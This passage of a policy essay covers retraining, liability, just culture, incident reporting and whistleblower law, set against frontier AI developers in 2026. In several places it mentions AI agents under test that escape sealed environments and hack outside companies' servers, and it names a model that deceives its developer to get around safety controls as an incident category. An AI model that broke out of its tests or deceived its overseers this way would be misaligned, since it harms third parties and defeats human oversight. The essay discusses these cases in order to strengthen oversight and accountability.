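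Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, offer an explanation for these results. They found that the tests helped by reminding people of the threat from time to time, while the training material contributed little because employees rarely read it. Even the people who clicked most often had trouble with attention rather than knowledge, so making them take a course did not help.

If that is right, it probably applies to other kinds of carelessness with AI. An official who approves a computer's recommendation without checking it usually knows the computer can be wrong. A lighter workload, or software that requires the official to enter a judgement before seeing the recommendation, would probably help more than another warning.

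### The EU's AI literacy duty

The European Union nevertheless relies on training for part of its AI law. Article 4 of the AI Act covers "AI literacy", the idea that people who work with AI systems should understand them well enough to use them sensibly. It applies to both developers and deployers.

The original article required these organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, an amendment has required them only to take measures to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a sufficient level, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The duty is still binding. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that EU governments had wanted to make it voluntary,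 while the European Parliament had wanted something more prescriptive.

An employer could therefore comply with a course that its staff click through in ten seconds. The old wording was stricter, but without an agreed way to measure AI literacy, many employers would probably have used certificates of attendance to show compliance.

### Training people to run agents and safety tests

Staff who test AI agents at frontier developers need more than AI literacy. Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and let testing continue. A lecture on the importance of alerts would probably not have changed that decision. The difficult parts of the job are judging an unclear signal under time pressure and stopping an expensive test that colleagues are waiting for, and staff can practise both.

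Training has to resemble the work. A developer could plant suspicious activity in an ordinary test without telling the team on duty, such as signs that an agent in a sealed environment has started contacting outside computers. Some of these drills should have a harmless explanation, so that staff do not learn to stop everything. Managers also need to take part, because an engineer who stops a test and then hears a manager complain will hesitate next time. The veterans' hospitals closed their operating rooms so that surgeons would attend training with the nurses, and a developer may have to pause its tests for the same reason.

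Teams would have to repeat the drills. Evidence from security courses suggests that a year between drills is too long, and short ones every month or two would also remind people of the danger. Too many drills could tire people and teach them to assume that every alarm is an exercise, so the developer would have to watch for that.

The developer should measure what people do in the drills instead of asking whether they enjoyed them. It could record how long a team takes to stop the agent, whether anyone cuts off its network access, whether they call the right person, and how often they stop a test for no good reason. Results depend heavily on the difficulty of the test, as the phishing emails showed, so teams with and without the training should face the same scenario. A company that cannot train everyone at once could draw lots to decide which teams go first and use the others as a control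 group. The Veterans Health Administration could have done this when it introduced its programme over two years, and its results would have been much easier to trust.

Drills can also show where training is the wrong remedy. If one team in five forgets to cut off the agent's network access, the company should make the system do it automatically whenever someone stops a test.

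## Does the threat of being sued or prosecuted make organisations safer?

Unlike retraining, which is aimed at staff, the threat of a lawsuit gives the organisation itself a financial incentive to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it would avoid, an effect economists call deterrence.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand used the same comparison as a test of negligence, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

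Suppose a warehouse has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $5 million of damage to its neighbours, and sprinklers costing $30,000 a year would prevent it. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5 million, or $50,000 a year, so a company without sprinklers is negligent. If the sprinklers cost $80,000 a year, the company could go without them and owe nothing after a fire. Under strict liability, a company without sprinklers would owe the damages at either price, but installing them would still save it money only at the lower price.

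The two rules differ more over accidents that reasonable care does not prevent. Victims bear the cost of these accidents under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability, so only strict liability gives the company a financial reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

Deterrence also depends on the company expecting to pay in full. If only half the neighbours would sue and win, going without sprinklers costs the company an expected $25,000 a year, which is less than the price of the sprinklers.

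### Shavell's four conditions

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

| Question | Liability works better if | Regulation works better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk? | The company knows more than a regulator about the danger and the cost of reducing it | The regulator knows more, perhaps because it can fund research that no single company would pay for |
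| Can the company pay? | Its assets cover the worst harm it could do | The harm could exceed its assets |
| Can it escape a lawsuit? | Victims know who harmed them and have enough at stake to sue | The harm is thinly spread, takes years to appear or is hard to trace |
| What does enforcement cost? | Accidents are rare, so courts seldom have to act | Inspectors can check compliance cheaply, and lawsuits would be frequent and expensive |

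Most real risks fall on both sides of the table, and Shavell concluded that society should generally use liability and regulation together.

Frontier AI is a mixed case too. Developers know far more about their systems than any regulator does, which favours liability. But in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a victim who never learns that a criminal used AI to steal their bank login. They would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, but they see liability as a useful stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. A final judgment can take years or even decades, though they note that the prospect of long litigation can itself make a company more careful.

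The developers' better knowledge helps only if they look for problems. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that liability may discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that gets a worrying test result has created evidence that a future plaintiff could use.

Prosecution gives managers a different incentive from a lawsuit, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or the shareholders. However, prosecutors need stronger proof than plaintiffs do, and they may settle, as they did with Boeing. They also charge so few companies over accidents that researchers have little to compare, so the best studies of deterrence are about civil liability.

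### Small aircraft after 1994

By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against manufacturers over aircraft that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats. A typical manufacturer faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s, and 80 by 2001.

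In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used this law to test how liability affects accidents. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the law. They adjusted for model, year of manufacture and the gradual effects of age. Once owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer, the chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 0.74% a year to about 0.66%.

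In one check, planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed a fall of about 12%. The effect disappeared when the researchers reran the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, so turning 18 did not in itself make a plane safer. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a fall of about 15%, although that could have been due to chance. The version published in 2012 reported a main effect of 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

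They favour moral hazard as the explanation, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear the cost. After the law, owners retired old planes sooner. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low level. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The data on these habits came from accident reports, which probably underrepresent careful pilots, so the researchers also looked separately at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather.

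This is good evidence that who pays for accidents affects how people behave. It does not show that manufacturers ignore liability, because they had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could no longer do much about them. The law shifted the cost of accidents from manufacturers, who had little control over whether they happened, to pilots, who had a lot. A hospital that knows an AI developer will pay for every error could likewise become less careful about checking the system's advice.

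Heavy liability can also make products so expensive that people keep using old ones. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the small aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase, and estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The recession of the early 1980s probably reduced sales too, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

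### Medical malpractice

There is far more data from medicine, because American patients often sue their doctors and states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater risk of being sued is associated with better care. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

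| Outcome | Studies | No link found | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths in other kinds of care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

In the studies that found a link, the evidence was mostly limited or appeared in only some of the analyses. The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

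Zabinski and Black found evidence to the contrary. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could receive for pain and suffering. The researchers compared hospital records from before and after the caps in these states and in states that had not changed their laws. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes a version of their study that covered 31 states and 22 measures of patient safety. After the caps, malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31% and preventable adverse events rose by 16%.

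This design is stronger than a simple comparison of states with and without caps, because it measures how each state changed. But only five states adopted caps, and something else could have happened in them at the same time. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) also reports increases in certain non-fatal events but no clear effect on deaths.

Reviewers disagree about what this evidence shows. Needleman argues that many of the studies in the 2020 review were too small to detect an effect, so their lack of statistical significance does not mean that liability made no difference. He adds that the results of nearly all the studies of legal reforms pointed towards worse care when liability fell. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, weighed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages generally did not harm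 patients, though they accept that imprecise results are hard to interpret. Needleman was arguing against California's cap. A hospital association funded Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, which had not been peer reviewed.

Active-duty patients in the American military cannot sue the doctors who treat them on base. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that this immunity led to fewer diagnostic procedures and lower spending on hospital stays, but that a study of births found no detectable harm to mothers or babies. So the threat of a lawsuit changes what doctors do, but some of that change is "defensive medicine", which means ordering tests to guard against a lawsuit rather than to help the patient.

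### Why the threat may not reach doctors

Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, give several reasons why malpractice law may deter so little. Many patients whom doctors injure through negligence never sue, and some patients sue without good cause. If lawsuits seem random, a doctor has little reason to think better care will prevent them. Doctors also tend to know little about the law in their state and pick up their beliefs from rumours and anecdotes, so they may not change their behaviour when a legislature reduces damages.

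Insurance weakens the threat further. Most doctors carry it, so a careless doctor usually loses time and reputation in a lawsuit rather than savings.

Of the 37 studies, 21 measured the threat of liability by the number or cost of claims or the price of insurance, all of which also rise when doctors provide worse care. If careless hospitals attract more lawsuits and lawsuits make hospitals more careful, the two effects can cancel out in the data.

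The content of the law may matter more than the size of the payments. Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied states that changed the standard of care courts expect from doctors. They found that treatment seemed to improve when states raised the standard, but found no sign that it got worse when states lowered it. Doctors can follow a clear standard, whereas a cap on damages only changes how much they might owe for falling short of it.

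Making people pay for their own mistakes also seems to help. Under "joint and several" liability, a patient can collect the full damages from any one of several defendants, so a careless doctor may be able to rely on the hospital to pay. Some states have limited this rule. In studies of childbirth, Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which care improved after such limits, three with no clear effect and none in which care got worse. The Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, spreads the cost of nuclear accidents across the industry.

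Most of these studies test how the threat of being sued affects individual doctors, even though many medical errors have organisational causes. Sage and Underhill think that making hospitals liable for malpractice would probably improve safety more, because a hospital can change staffing, equipment and procedures. This is plausible and fits Reason's view of accidents, but the malpractice studies don't test it.

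### Workplaces and workers' compensation

Under workers' compensation, employers pay fixed benefits, usually through insurance, to employees who are injured at work, whoever was at fault. In return, employees generally give up the right to sue. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own injury record, so each injury makes its insurance more expensive. Small employers pay closer to the average for their industry, which gives them less financial reason to prevent injuries.

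The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be more than 20% higher without this system. Deaths are a better measure of safety than minor injuries, because employees have more reason to report a sprained back when benefits become more generous, so recorded injuries can rise even while workplaces are getting safer.

An older case had the opposite result. Price Fishback found in 1987 that fatal accidents in American coal mines increased after states introduced workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. Miners then often worked far from any supervisor. Fishback suggested that mine owners found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to watch every miner, while miners worried less about the financial cost of an injury. As with small aircraft, the cost fell on someone other than the person with the most control over the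 risk.

Studies of road accidents have also produced mixed evidence. Nearly a dozen have tried to measure whether liability law makes drivers more careful, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research. Taken together, the evidence from these fields is enough to show that liability sometimes deters. But the effect seems to depend on whether the party who pays can control the risk, knows the law, and believes that taking care will save money.

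### Reputation can cost more than damages

After a scandal, a company can lose customers, investors and staff as well as money in court. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misrepresenting their accounts. They estimated how much each company lost through damage to its reputation by taking the fall in its share price and subtracting the part due to legal penalties and the correction of the false accounts. On average, this loss was about 7.5 times the total legal penalties.

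Pollution seems to damage a company's reputation less than misleading investors does. In 2005 Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies accused of breaking environmental rules lost about as much in share value as they paid in legal penalties, which suggests that little of the loss came from damage to their reputation. This is probably because misled investors can take their money elsewhere, whereas people living downstream of a factory may never have bought anything from it.

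If AI follows the same pattern, reputation will protect customers better than bystanders, so liability will matter more for bystanders. A hospital can stop paying for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but the victim of a hacker who used an AI model has no such payments to stop.

The two kinds of pressure also work together. Sage and Underhill point out that a lawsuit can reveal why someone was injured, and that customers may avoid a company because they read that someone sued it. A lawsuit that ends in modest damages can therefore still be expensive for the company. A confidential settlement removes much of that effect.

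### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers have cited court cases invented by chatbots in their court filings, and this mistake has already led to many penalties. In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to attract wide publicity. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would stop many other professionals from making the same mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that assumption naive.

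Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes court decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing and find or imply that someone relied on invented material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was to blame. The figures for 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest figures come from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

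| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that. Of the latest total, 1,492 cases were in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of those, and lawyers for 587. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

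Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court found that the lawyers had tried to cover up their use of fake cases by deleting them but keeping the arguments that relied on them. These figures include orders to pay the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The database records a professional sanction in 116 cases, about one in five. For example, in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each.

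Hand's comparison suggests why the fines alone may not deter much. Suppose that checking every citation in a document takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, and that skipping the check carries a 1 in 50 chance of a $3,000 fine. The expected fine is only $60. A suspension or a humiliating headline would do far more harm, so the threat to their career probably matters more to many lawyers than the fine, but people who represent themselves have no licence to lose.

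The threat also has no effect on a lawyer who sees no need to check. Some tools sold to lawyers look up real documents before they answer, which makes them seem trustworthy. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. In April 2026, in the case of a lawyer who admitted using one of them, an appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted company provides the tool.

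### Why the rising count is hard to interpret

The number of cases can rise even if the penalties work, because it also depends on how many lawyers use AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year, and 2% of them, or 200, contain an invented citation. Two years later they file 100,000, but fear of punishment has made them more careful, and the rate has fallen to 1%, or 1,000 documents. The penalties have halved the error rate, yet the number of cases could rise fivefold. Better AI tools could also lower the error rate, even without penalties.

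Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fakes. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the increase, and asks why, if so, nobody has found many cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database records court decisions, and courts seldom re-examine documents in closed cases, so a fake that nobody noticed in 2023 would probably still be missing from the count. The number of cases therefore cannot measure deterrence without figures for how many documents lawyers prepared with AI and how many fakes went unnoticed.

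Courts could find out by checking the citations in a random sample of filings every year, which would give them an error rate that does not depend on whether an opponent noticed the errors. They could then compare courts with different rules. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, while the federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected a similar certificate. If the error rate fell faster where lawyers had to sign, that would be much better evidence than the total number of lawyers caught.

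## Can staff report mistakes freely if mistakes can be punished?

Staff can report honest mistakes fairly freely if their employer and the authorities promise not to punish them for those mistakes. Such promises have existed in aviation for about 50 years but have hardly begun to appear in AI law. Safety culture and retraining both depend on people admitting errors. A company cannot teach its staff to avoid a mistake that nobody has mentioned. Discipline, fines and lawsuits are supposed to make people careful, but they also give people a reason to hide what went wrong.

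GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation specialists, wrote a guide to this problem that gives the arguments for and against punishing carelessness. Supporters argue that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to think before they act. Opponents reply that the threat cannot influence careless people, because they are unaware of the risk they are taking. That reply is slightly overstated, since someone who fears punishment may check their work more often. But after a mistake, people often know what they did, and the threat gives them a reason to keep quiet.

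### How American pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

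The FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports, because it expected more of them if an outside body kept the names secret. NASA has run the system since April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how pilots can report mistakes to NASA. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude by mistake and reports it. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy of the strip and deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA cannot use the report to punish the pilot.

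The FAA may still learn about the mistake in another way, for example from radar. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
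- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names, so nobody can escape prosecution by filing one. The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so a passenger can still sue.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually receives over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots, 266 from air traffic controllers and 260 from mechanics. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it, but they do not measure how often mistakes happen, because most reporting is voluntary and some people never report. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents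 the reports have prevented.

### Denmark's experiment with secrecy

Denmark's experience gives a better idea of what protection does, because the rules there changed twice within a few years. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998 there were half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

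Parliament responded with a law that came into force in August 2001. Aviation staff now had to report safety problems, but the authority could not disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use them against the people who wrote them. Air traffic controllers were protected if they reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs.

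In the first year, Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. GAIN Working Group E also says that reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, a serious kind of event, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. So more than 900 of the new reports were about other problems, which controllers had apparently not been reporting at all. The 65-fold increase exaggerates how many dangerous events they had been hiding, although a threefold increase in the serious ones is still large.

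The Danish government's own account, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), puts the rise in reports about flight operations at more than 75%. But the law made reporting compulsory and protected reporters at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the protection. Controllers also received briefings, an electronic form and feedback on their reports. The fall in reports after 1997 is clearer evidence that exposure discourages reporting, because the Danish accounts mention no new duty or form at that time.

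The authority continued to receive an average of about 3,700 reports a year until early 2007. It learned from them that planes were entering runways without permission, mostly leisure flights at a single airport with a complicated layout and many student pilots. The authority ran a campaign about this in autumn 2002, and Christensen reports a gradual improvement. This is a plausible example of how reports prevent accidents, although the authority had no similar airport without a campaign to compare it with.

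Prosecutions can also discourage reporting. Italian courts gave long prison sentences to a controller and three administrators over the 2001 runway collision at Milan's Linate airport. Flight International wrote that such severe sentences "smacked of scapegoating" and would teach staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves. As evidence, it cited the Dutch air traffic control agency's experience after police prosecuted three controllers over an incident at Amsterdam's airport.

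### An engineer leaves a test connected to the internet

A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but still punishes reckless or intentional wrongdoing. Under the EU aviation law definition, which *Procedural justice for all* quotes, staff should not be punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

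Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests an agent's hacking skills. Company procedure requires disconnecting the test environment from the internet first. The engineer leaves it connected, and the agent breaks into another company's server. How the company should treat the engineer depends on why the environment was still connected.

James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, wrote questions for such cases. Did the person intend the action and its consequences? Were they under the influence of drink or drugs? Did they knowingly break a procedure, and was that procedure workable? Would an equally competent colleague have done the same? Have they done similar things before? The table applies these questions to three versions of the story.

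| Why the connection was open | What the questions reveal | What happens to the engineer | What the company should fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer misread a setting and thought it was off | An honest mistake that colleagues say they could have made | No punishment, but extra training if it keeps happening | The confusing setting, or software that lets a test start while connected |
| Everyone leaves it on, because working offline adds a day to each test | A knowing breach of a rule that the whole team ignores | Coaching, along with the rest of the team and the managers who allowed it | The procedure, if it is unworkable, or its enforcement |
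| The engineer's manager ordered them to disconnect it, but they wanted to finish early | A conscious and unjustified risk | Discipline, and possibly dismissal | Any bonus or deadline that made finishing early so attractive |

The shortcut is the hardest of the three to judge. GAIN Working Group E describes "yellow light" rules, which managers expect staff to break but enforce if there is an accident. If the company dismisses the one engineer whose test went wrong, the others will probably hide the shortcut instead of giving it up. But if it does nothing, they may think the shortcut is fine. The company could announce that it will not punish past use of the shortcut, make the offline procedure faster, and discipline anyone who leaves a test connected after that.

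An engineer who misreads a setting makes the same mistake whether the agent then breaks into a server or does nothing, so the company should treat the engineer the same way in both cases. This is hard to do because a bad outcome makes the mistake seem more obvious than it was. Dobbe describes this as hindsight bias, in which investigators focus on what the operator did wrong instead of what seemed sensible at the time. One remedy is to ask colleagues what they would have done with only the information the engineer had. Another is to keep the people who collect reports separate from those who decide on discipline.

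Even deliberate violations need some investigation. The psychologist Patrick Hudson observed in 2001 that most violations come from a desire to please. If a manager orders an engineer to disconnect a test and also demands the results by Friday, the engineer may have good reason to think the deadline matters more than the test.

A just culture only covers how the AI company treats its engineer, so the owner of the server could still sue the company for the damage, even if the company was right not to punish anyone. This removes much of the conflict between learning from mistakes and holding the company liable, because the company can pay for the harm without making its staff afraid to explain what happened.

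A similar real case had no obvious culprit. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. If Anthropic and the partner each thought the other had disconnected it, the arrangement between them needs fixing more than any individual's behaviour.

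Staff also have to believe the policy is fair. In *Procedural justice for all*, Woodlock studied aircraft maintenance engineers in several European countries. Fear of the law had the most influence in Portugal, and engineers in Sweden had the strongest sense that procedures were fair, even though EU law gave both groups the same definition of a just culture.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

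Companies, like their staff, are tempted not to record problems. The test results that Ramakrishnan expects developers to avoid creating could help victims prove that the model caused their injury. They could also show that the company knew about the danger, which would expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation.

Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a dangerous flaw but intends to release it anyway. If it investigates and the flaw later causes $100 million of harm, the victims can use its files as evidence and have an 80% chance of winning in court. If it doesn't investigate, they have a 30% chance. Investigating therefore raises the damages the developer can expect to pay for that harm from $30 million to $80 million.

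Makers of chemicals and cars face similar incentives, but regulators can order them to test their products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because no comparable regulator exists and society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He doubts that strict liability would solve it, because victims would still need to prove that the model caused the harm, and evidence of this would become even more damaging to the company. For example, a developer that lets customers use a model only through its own servers has records of what they did with it. Publishing the model for anyone to download is riskier, but it could reduce the developer's legal exposure, because the victim of a hacker may never be able to prove which model the hacker used.

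The argument explains developers' incentives convincingly, but Ramakrishnan does not measure how often they avoid investigating. Testing can also help a company in court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and OpenAI cited its safety testing in its defence as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. A developer willing to fix what it finds also has a much stronger reason to look, since fixing a problem may prevent the accident.

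Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that lawmakers could consider:

- Courts could add extra damages if a developer that loses a case had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or to take reasonable steps to do so.
- They could also add extra damages if it had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks regularly.
- After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could be personally liable if the company had not used such experts.
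- The company or its managers could face penalties if a comparable developer was already using a precaution that might have prevented the catastrophe.

The first change would have to be severe to work. In the example above, the court would need to add about $167 million before not looking cost the company as much as knowing (30% of $267 million is about $80 million). The extra must be this large because the company pays it only if the victims win, which is less likely if the company never looked.

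A court can check whether a company paid independent experts more easily than whether it looked hard enough. But Ramakrishnan himself points out that former employees of the big developers founded many of the leading testing organisations, and that these organisations need the developers' permission to study their models. The testing organisations may therefore hesitate to offend the developers. Personal liability would get managers' attention, although insurance could weaken this effect. The fourth change would help a good precaution spread once one company had adopted it, but it could make companies wary of adopting a precaution first if they expect to be judged by it later.

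Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do. That seems right, because an inspector can penalise a company for failing to investigate even if nobody has been hurt and nobody has sued.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record every safety objection and answer it in writing. This would make it harder for a manager to ignore an engineer. But victims' lawyers look for such records, so company lawyers may well advise staff to raise their concerns in conversation instead.

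### Legal protection for AI employees

An employee who reports their employer's conduct needs a different kind of protection from one who admits a mistake. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no lawbreaking. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 objecting to this gap and to broad confidentiality agreements. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

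Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denied the accusation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that such cases discourage everyone still at the company from raising concerns, because outsiders can almost never establish the real reason for a dismissal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch are campaigning for a stronger law, but their argument holds even if OpenAI's explanation is true.

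California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings.

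But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds the same danger, would have to rely on more general laws. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also does not protect someone who goes to the press.

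The EU's AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees. The directive protects people who report breaches of the act, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. This gap is smaller for the most powerful general-purpose models, because the act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and ignoring one could be a breach.

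The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, including those who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill through a fast-track procedure in late September 2026, but that it was still pending in November. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what the Democrats would do about AI.

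### Duties to report AI incidents

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

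Both laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition covers incidents that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that gets out of a test and is stopped before it does any damage is the AI equivalent of the flight that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974, but the incident might not have to be reported under either law.

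A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further in some ways. It would make the largest developers report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for companies that break its rules. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could suspend much of California's law. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a voluntary reporting system instead.

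The FAA promises to waive penalties for pilots who promptly report honest mistakes, but neither California nor the EU promises this to AI engineers or companies. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI, modelled on NASA's. Anonymity would be harder in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots. Even without names, a detailed account of a failed test could reveal which company ran it, and perhaps which team. Besides removing names, a reporting system for AI would therefore need to limit who can read the reports and how courts can use them, as Denmark did.

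## What have frontier AI companies done, and how did it hold up in 2026?

Frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, set up committees to review their models and opened channels for employees to raise concerns. Even so, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing hacked into other organisations in 2026. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

### Frameworks, committees and the EU's code

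A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and which safeguards it must have before it goes further. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Under the version OpenAI published in 2025, an internal advisory group reviews the test results, executives decide whether to go further, and a board committee oversees them.

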